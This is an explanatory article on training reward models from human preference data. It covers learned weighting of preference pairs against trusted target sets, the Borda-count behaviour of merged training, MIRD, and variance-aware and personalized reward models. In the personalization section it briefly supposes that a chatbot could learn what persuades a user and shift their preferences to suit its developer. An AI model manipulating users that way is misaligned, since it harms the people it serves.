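The rule has 4,609 parameters regardless of dataset size. With about 45,000 training pairs, it reduced the loss about as much as separate weights did. The team learned the rule with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, then used it unchanged to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It improved on unweighted training at every size, including on a pool with about 3.5 times as many human labels as the one used to learn it.

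Since the rule uses only text, two people who make the same choice about the same pair always get the same weight, even if one of them usually clicks at random. Annotator type or labelling speed would be natural additions, but they seem untested here.

### The Arena experiments

The main training data was the 155,577 Arena votes. One target set, STEM, had 6,796 preferences about science, mathematics and code, labelled by qualified annotators or by checks of mathematical correctness. The other, Expert, had 3,000 Arena votes on unusually sophisticated prompts. Their separate test sets had 6,796 and 547 pairs, respectively.

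On the STEM test set, weighting lowered the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Giving every pair a probability of 50% would produce a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted reward model was barely better than guessing. Weighting raised the geometric mean probability given to the preferred response from 52% to 57%. In a separate comparison on the same pool, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, while the best method that kept or deleted whole pairs reached 0.619.

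Deleting most of the pool was particularly harmful. One selection method, TracIn, kept the 10% of pairs that it scored as most useful. This badly distorted the data's preference for length, with the shorter response winning 81% of the kept pairs, compared with 40% in the full pool. The test loss rose to 1.74.

#### Bots and AI labels

The team mixed 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as bots or manipulation with between 10,000 and 100,000 human votes. Without weighting, the flagged examples raised the loss on Expert, especially when there were few human votes. Weighting restored performance in almost all the mixtures. The algorithm had no access to Arena's flags, but the flagged examples' weights fell during training. Robust weights based on agreement would work poorly if bots supplied most of the data, but a sound target set can still be used to identify which pairs help.

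Another experiment combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash on different pairs. Gemini's labels match the human votes 68% of the time. When every pair counted equally, training on the mixture gave a higher loss on Expert than training on the human votes alone. With learned weights, the mixture gave the lowest loss of all. The larger amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the unweighted mixture contained the same data.

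#### Agreement with the leaderboard

The target doesn't have to be a loss on preference pairs. Arena ranks chatbots by how often people vote for them, and a reward model can produce its own ranking from the average score it gives each chatbot's responses. Ranks change in jumps and have no useful derivative, so the team used a smooth approximation. If sᵢ is the average score of chatbot i and c is a small constant,

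$$\text{smooth rank}_i = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j - s_i}{c}\right)$$

Each chatbot with a clearly higher score adds almost 1 to the rank, and each one with a clearly lower score adds almost 0. The reward model was still trained on the Bradley-Terry loss, and only the weights were tuned for agreement between the rankings. The table shows results for chatbots left out of the tuning, with the middle half of the nine splits in brackets.

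| What the weights were tuned for | Rank correlation, first split | Rank correlation, median of nine splits | Average error in places, median of nine splits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (all pairs equal) | 0.54 | 0.83 (0.79 to 0.94) | 9.3 |
| Bradley-Terry loss | 0.57 | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.94) | 7.9 |
| Agreement with the leaderboard | 0.63 | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.96) | 6.2 |

Training the reward model directly on the smooth ranks gave a correlation of only 0.33 in the first split. The results in that split differ greatly from the medians, which shows how much they depend on which chatbots are held out.

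The loss in the STEM experiment could have fallen just because the scores became less extreme. That alone would leave a ranking unchanged, so in the ranking result the weights must have changed which responses score higher. But ranking chatbots correctly on average is easier than judging single responses. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on PRISM had learned to favour certain models' styles, and tuning for a leaderboard could encourage the same bias. Holding out chatbots reduces this risk, though related models may share a style.

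#### How strong the evidence is

Several members of the team work at Arena, which has a practical interest in the result. Arena now uses a reward model to rank new chatbots before enough people have voted, and reports a rank correlation above 0.98 with later votes. Nearly all the training data in the experiments came from Arena votes, and the team didn't report training a chatbot with the weighted reward models. There appears to be no independent replication or published criticism yet.

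Work by other teams supports the general idea. In *DORM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also learned weights for preference data from a validation set. Their reward model scored 90.5% on RewardBench after training on 50,000 examples, about the same as a model trained on at least ten times as many. A chatbot they trained with it won 61.2% of comparisons with one trained using a baseline reward model. *DORM* used a different method and starting model from the Arena experiments, so it is not a replication. In *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Patil, Boardley and colleagues (2024) confirmed that the older single-step method beats unweighted training on unbalanced sets of images, though their accuracy was lower than in the original paper.

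### Compared with a meta-analysis

Dataweighting doesn't require an estimate of τ or an assumption about how true effects are distributed. It can also weight pairs within a dataset differently, keeping UltraFeedback's useful pairs and discounting the rest, whereas a meta-analysis gives UltraFeedback one weight for each effect.

This method doesn't measure disagreement. A pair may have a low weight because its label is wrong, its topic is irrelevant, or its labeller wanted something different from the people who created the target set. Its weight also depends on the other pairs in the pool, so a dataset's average weight doesn't measure its quality. As with filtering, an analyst should first estimate the effects from the original labels.

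The target set has a similar role to a very large trial in medicine, which researchers often use as the standard for judging smaller ones. Kastrati and colleagues found that large and small trials differed by more than chance in only 2 of 35 comparisons of main outcomes. Small trials published before the large one had odds ratios about 10% more favourable than those published after it, perhaps because the large trial influenced later research. They also warn that the two kinds of trial may enrol different patients, so a difference in results need not mean that the small trials were wrong.

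A target set is much smaller than such a trial, its authority depends on someone's decision to trust it, and it is used to set the weights. If reviewers had weighted the early magnesium trials by how well they reproduced ISIS-4, the average would have matched ISIS-4 automatically and added nothing to it. Data weighting avoids this circularity only partly. The target set is used to determine which pairs matter, but the reward model still learns from the pool about thousands of topics that the target set doesn't cover. On the preferences that the target set does measure, agreement with it is no evidence that the result is right.

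### When the target set is small, biased or incomplete

#### Too few target pairs

A target set can be small, and even fewer of its pairs may bear on a particular attribute. Suppose 25 of 250 target pairs contrast a cautious answer with a less cautious one, and the intended users prefer caution 60% of the time. There is a 15% chance that the cautious answer wins fewer than half of the 25, which would move the weights in the wrong direction.

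Tuning many weights makes this worse. Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of overfitting when they tuned 270,679 weights using a handful of target examples. Driss and colleagues saw it too when they tuned weights for all 155,577 votes on the 3,000 Expert pairs. The first few adjustments lowered the test loss, but later ones lowered only the target loss. They used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop. That is a small sample, and a developer who can get more pairs should use them.

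Zhang and colleagues add another protection by keeping the weights close to a prior guess. Their penalty grows with the squared distance from a starting weight, which is high when the reward model is uncertain about an example and low when the model's prediction contradicts the label. Giving contradicted labels a low starting weight is risky for preference data, because annotators who sincerely hold a minority view also contradict the model's predictions.

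Target pairs can also serve as ordinary training data. Driss and colleagues added STEM pairs to a pool of 33,000 Arena votes. They got a lower test loss when they kept 250 STEM pairs to tune the weights and trained on the rest than when they used all the STEM pairs for either purpose. This held for every number of STEM pairs they tried, from about 1,700 to 6,796. A developer with a few thousand trusted labels therefore shouldn't reserve them all for the target set.

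#### A biased standard

A biased target set can pass nearly all of its bias to the reward model, because the algorithm gives more weight to pairs that reproduce that bias. If hurried annotators labelled the target pairs and rewarded length, the algorithm will give less weight to careful judgements elsewhere in the pool.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) shows how much the target set determines what counts as an error. The study reversed some labels in the helpful part of HH-RLHF to create a bias towards long responses, then searched for those labels using 2,629 validation pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and short. This search found the reversed labels better than the alternatives did. But if the preferred responses in the validation set had been long and thorough, the search would probably have flagged different labels as biased.

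Even the target sets in the Arena experiments are less authoritative than their names suggest. "Expert" refers to the prompts, and Arena's anonymous visitors still supply the labels. In the mathematical part of STEM, "preferred" means correct, so those pairs provide little information about when a chatbot should refuse a request. Tuning for Arena's leaderboard means accepting its voters' dislike of refusals.

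#### People missing from the target set

If the target set includes no pharmacists, pharmacists' pairs will tend to lose weight wherever their preferences differ from those of the people in the set. The algorithm treats their dislike of repeated warnings the same way as a bot's votes, since both raise the target loss.

Including a small group in the target set in proportion to its numbers may not be enough to protect its preferences. Suppose pharmacists supply 2% of the target pairs. A change in the weights that lowers everyone else's loss by 0.02 and raises the pharmacists' loss by 0.5 still lowers the average by about 0.01, so the algorithm would accept it. The developer would notice the pharmacists' higher loss only by measuring each group's loss separately.

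*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found a related problem with a different kind of reweighting, meant to make predictions fairer between two groups. In simulations where the group with more true cases was a minority, reweighting made the model miss 6 percentage points more of that group's true cases. About three quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from this harm. The study doesn't concern preference data, but it is a good reason to check each group's results as well as the gap between them.

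*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) uses several validation sets as targets instead of one. It learns a weight for each training dataset, looking for weights at which the reward model can't improve on one validation set without getting worse on another. Many sets of weights can meet this condition, so the developer still has to choose between them, but the choice is explicit.

A sensible target set would therefore start with a random sample of the intended users' prompts, with extra labels from small groups and separate test pairs for each group. The set also needs renewing, because a weighting rule learned from last year's labels may favour preferences that people no longer have. Arena reports that its users' idea of a good response changes over time.

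## Keeping the disagreement in the reward model

Most of the methods described so far produce one number for how much people value caution. In the example with five datasets, the random-effects average is 0.30, but none of the five groups has that value. An average is still useful in medicine when groups differ, because a doctor often can't tell in advance how a patient will respond. But an average preference may not be anyone's actual preference, and choosing it is a decision about whose wishes count.

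Training the language model makes this worse. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines that 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. A Bradley-Terry model represents this split as a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With the penalty strength of 0.1 from Dong and colleagues' experiments, that gap multiplies the odds of a direct answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A chatbot that initially gave each kind of answer half the time would then give direct ones 98% of the time, even though the reward model represents the 60/40 split accurately.

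A prediction interval would show how widely groups differ, but not how to handle those differences. Liu and colleagues argue that the main statistical problem is deciding what to estimate, which could be an average preference, a subgroup's, one person's or some robust compromise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that pooling many people's comparisons "does not recover a neutral 'human preference'".

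### What merged training recovers

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what merged training does recover. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions applied. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response a is its average chance of beating a response drawn at random from the set 𝒜:

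$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b), \qquad P(a \succ a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The table shows their example with three responses, here named X, Y and Z. The last column adds Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the win rates, with Z's score set to zero.

| Response | Value to people | Average value | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Borda count | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
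| X | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to 40% | 6.0 | | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| Y | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 40% | | 90% | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Z | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | | 0.33 | 0 |

X has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others, but the reward model ranks Y first. It predicts that Y beats X 54% of the time, although X wins 60% of those comparisons. The model rates Y so highly because almost everyone prefers Y to Z. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of Borda-like training to favor consensus candidates and obscure sharp disagreement.

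The ranking also depends on which responses people compare. Without Z, X would come first, even though nobody's opinion of X or Y had changed. The choice of models that write a dataset's responses can therefore affect which preferences win. Annotators can also change the ranking by misreporting their preferences. If a fifth of all annotators, all of whom favor X, falsely claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's Borda count would fall to 0.53 and X would win.

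The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the model can give each response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward models are trained on only a sparse sample of comparisons and must generalize across prompts, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

If hidden context adds random noise with the same distribution to every response, merged training ranks responses by their average value, as most developers would want. Ordinary carelessness may fit this description reasonably well. But when people want different things, no algorithm can always recover the average values from comparisons alone. Suppose half of users prefer response V to W and the other half prefer W. V might be worth 3 points more than W to its supporters and 1 point less to everyone else, or 1 point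 more to its supporters and 3 points less to everyone else. V has the higher average value in the first case and W in the second, yet both cases produce the same labels if people always pick the response they value more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Training on the merged preferences would teach the chatbot to leave the grant out. This would save most users a little reading, but low-income users could lose their way of paying for college.

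### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Another approach keeps a distribution over possible reward functions instead of settling on one. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies how to build such a distribution from two conflicting rewards. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Learning from her words gives high confidence that she prefers toast, while learning from her behaviour gives high confidence that she prefers cake.

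The standard Bayesian approach multiplies the two likelihoods:

$$p(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_1, \tilde\theta_2) \propto p(\theta)\, p(\tilde\theta_1 \mid \theta)\, p(\tilde\theta_2 \mid \theta)$$

Suppose two sources estimate the same reward effect, one at +2 and the other at −2, each with normally distributed error and a standard error of 0.2. With a flat prior, multiplying their likelihoods gives a posterior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.14, which matches a fixed-effect average. We would then be very confident in a value that is ten times the original standard error away from both estimates. At least one estimate must rest on a wrong assumption, so the added precision is false.

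Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose four properties for a better distribution:

- It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs. If one source suggests that Alice cares mostly about a flight's price and the other that she cares mostly about its length, she may want a flight that is neither the cheapest nor the fastest.
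- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. Otherwise an assistant could be too uncertain to do anything.
- The behaviours that the two sources recommend should be about equally likely, even if one source uses larger numbers.

No method can fully satisfy all four. Including more possible rewards protects against errors in the sources, but leaves less certainty about what to do.

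Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a reward that someone wrote down as evidence about what they want in the situations they had in mind. MIRD first draws a random share b between 0 and 1. It then simulates a set of behaviours in which a share b comes from an agent pursuing the first reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the second. Finally, it infers a single reward that would explain the whole mixture. Repeating this with different values of b produces the distribution. If F counts how often each feature occurs, every reward θ in the distribution satisfies

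$$F^{\theta} = b\,F^{\tilde\theta_1} + (1-b)\,F^{\tilde\theta_2}$$

Following any of these rewards therefore gives an expected result at least as good as following the worse of the two original rewards. Averaging the original rewards doesn't guarantee this, because an agent may then choose an option it wouldn't choose under either one alone. A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates agents whose rewards take some feature weights from one original reward and some from the other.

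The team tested these methods in a small simulated kitchen, where an agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. None of these steps could be undone, so the agent used a planning method that avoids ruling out plausible goals. In one test, the first reward strongly favoured cake, the second strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough and stopped, which kept cake and toast possible. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because both sources might have been wrong about their favourites and pasta might have been best. Adding the two rewards made the agent finish either cake or toast.

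In another test, one source gave toast a reward of 1 and the other gave cake a reward between 0.01 and 0.7. When the two rewards were simply added, the agent always produced toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the larger reward overwhelmed the smaller one less often than with the other methods, although the agent sometimes did nothing. These experiments are small, with five random seeds, two sources and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Each draw from the distribution also requires solving a separate inference problem, which would take a lot of computation in a realistic setting.

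No one appears to have published a version of MIRD for language models. One step might be easier there. The formula for the ideal trained model can be rearranged to give the reward that would produce any mixture of two chatbots π₁ and π₂:

$$r_b(x,y) = \eta \log \frac{b\,\pi_1(y \mid x) + (1-b)\,\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose one chatbot gives a blunt answer 90% of the time, a careful one 1% and a vague compromise 9%, while another gives the blunt answer 1% of the time, the careful one 90% and the compromise 9%. An equal mixture of the two gives the compromise 9% of the time, but a chatbot trained on the average of their rewards would give it 32% of the time.

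### Predicting how much people disagree

Later work has mostly kept the idea of a distribution but applied it to each response's score. The simplest version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every response. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this version and one that spreads probability over ten possible scores. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of HH-RLHF, judging helpfulness examples by harmlessness and vice versa, so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. They checked whether each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 187 prompts designed to trick chatbots. The "cautious" versions rank each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores.

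| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

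Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself, but applying the cautious rule to the model with ten possible scores roughly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with ordinary merging. The mean-and-variance model's improvement was only nine prompts and could be chance.

The models were also useful for detecting conflict in the data. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two together. Like I², this measure is a proportion, so it depends on how much the responses differ in quality as well as on how much people disagree.

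Comparisons alone leave the scale of these means and standard deviations undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, from May 2026, fixes the scale with two quality thresholds, t₁ and t₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that a response's value exceeds each threshold, then

$$\sigma = \frac{t_2-t_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

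With thresholds at −1 and 1, if a response passes the first for 84% of people and the second for 16%, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so people disagree more.

The team trained reward models on four datasets in which several people or AI judges had labelled each pair. When 3-billion-parameter models were trained on MultiPref, the new versions scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the ordinary model did slightly better, scoring 59.3% against 58.2% for one of the new versions. Using only half of the threshold labels reduced accuracy only a little.

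Modelling disagreement may not have caused the improvement. The threshold labels came from DeepSeek's language models or from an existing reward model, and the ordinary models didn't get this extra information. The labels also record whether one judge's score passed a cut-off, not the share of people who would consider the response good, so the estimated variance may partly reflect how hard that judge is to predict.

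Even a perfectly estimated variance shows only that people disagree, not who wants what. Suppose that mentioning the Pell Grant is worth −1 to 80% of students and +10 to the other 20%, while leaving it out is worth zero. Mentioning it has a mean value of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A cautious rule that uses the 1st percentile of a normal distribution would score the mention at −9.0 and leave it out. The same rule that helps against harmful answers would also remove information that matters a lot to a minority. It would be better to find out which students need that information.

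### Inferring one person's preferences

A personalized reward model takes information about the user as an additional input. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give a model several of one person's choices and ask it to predict the next, without changing the model's parameters. They prove that a simplified version can remain wrong about some new people even with unlimited examples, because choices reveal strong preferences poorly. In their setup, each choice is labeled +1 or −1, and the average label only roughly doubles, from 0.46 to 0.96, when the preference becomes four times as strong, from a score gap of 1 to a gap of 4.

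Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In a standard psychological model of decisions, people choose faster when their preference is stronger, and

$$\frac{\text{average label}}{\text{average response time}} = 2 \times \text{score gap}$$

This ratio grows in proportion to the gap. In simulations with GPT-2, a small language model, accuracy on people unlike those in training rose from 69.4% to 87.5% when the model also received response times. In data from 42 people choosing between foods, accuracy on people from a group left out of training rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples per person, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four.

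Sun and colleagues describe the failure as a fundamental limit of binary labels, but their proof covers only a simplified model that processes the examples in a fixed, linear way. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the pairs are varied enough, an unlimited number of choices would determine a person's preferences, so a better method could find them. Response times would also be harder to use for chatbots, because people spend much longer reading two long answers than choosing between them.

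Recent tests raise doubts about how much some personalized models learn about the user. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reversed the labels in a user's examples, which should describe someone with the opposite tastes, and found that a model's scores barely changed. The paper proposes briefly training part of the model on each user's examples instead. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) gave users the settings fitted to someone else, which changed the measured quality of the selected texts by at most 0.0008 on a 0-to-1 scale for every trained method. Both tests are worth running on any personalized reward model, since good average accuracy can come entirely from preferences that everyone shares.

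### Arguments for and against personalization

Gârbacea makes the broadest case for personalized training in a position paper from June 2026 that reports no new experiments. She argues mainly that people with minority tastes would get better answers without anyone else getting worse ones. She cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* points out, however, that LaMP provides users' histories but no preference labels, so those gains provide little evidence about personalized reward models.

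Critics reply that many behaviours should be the same for everyone. If each user's chatbot behaves differently, it is hard to audit the system or hold its developer responsible. Gârbacea accepts part of this and proposes limits. Tone, length and technical level can vary freely, sensitive topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and protection from harm must not depend on the user's wishes. This division is sensible but doesn't settle the hardest cases. Arena's voters and HH-RLHF's annotators seem to disagree about when a chatbot should refuse, which is partly a dispute about where those limits belong.

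Personal data are also scarce. Ten independent choices about caution give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.63. If people's true preferences have a standard deviation of 0.6, partial pooling would keep only about half of the distance between one person's estimate and the average. *PerSPL* (2026) uses a user's few existing choices to predict labels for other responses, then trains on those predictions. The predictions add no new information about the user, so training on them could reinforce early mistakes. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses anonymous data to learn the main ways people differ, then estimates how much each one matters to a new user from their answers to questions.

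Personalization can also entrench wishes that harm the user or other people. A chatbot that always agrees with someone's political views may make them less likely to reconsider. One that has learned what persuades a person could change their preferences to suit its developer. Gârbacea suggests letting users inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned, and exposing them to other views. These proposals are reasonable, but she offers no evidence that they work. She also argues that training on averages has its own drawbacks, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on a disputed question.

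*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a way to personalize answers without a separate chatbot for every user. One shared chatbot writes several answers, and a personalized reward model picks among them. A developer could first apply the same safety rules to all the candidates, so that a user's preferences affect only the choice among acceptable answers.

### Deciding when to average

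How a developer should treat disagreement depends on whether it comes from noise, context or values. Noise should be averaged out, using partial pooling when some groups have few labels.

If context explains the disagreement, the reward model needs that context as an input. For example, the college chatbot's reward model needs family income. Tastes that affect only the user, such as a preference for short answers, should also be inputs.

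If people's values conflict on something that must be the same for everyone, the developer needs an explicit rule for combining them. Merged training already applies a rule close to the Borda count, weighting each group by its number of labels. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training losses that correspond to other voting rules, so developers can choose one deliberately. In the example with X, Y and Z, a rule that counts how many rivals each response beats by majority vote would choose X instead of Y.

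The rule for combining groups' preferences can matter as much as the data. Suppose that the five groups in the caution example represent equal numbers of users, that their estimates are exact, and that the chatbot must treat everyone alike. The average preference for caution is 0.28. The median is 0.50, which would win a majority vote against any other level if each group voted for the level closer to its own. Minimising the largest distance from any group gives 0.10, halfway between A's 0.80 and E's −0.60. The developer can't determine which rule is fairest by collecting more labels. The developer should choose a rule before seeing which groups benefit, publish the reasons, and report how well the finished reward model predicts each group's choices.
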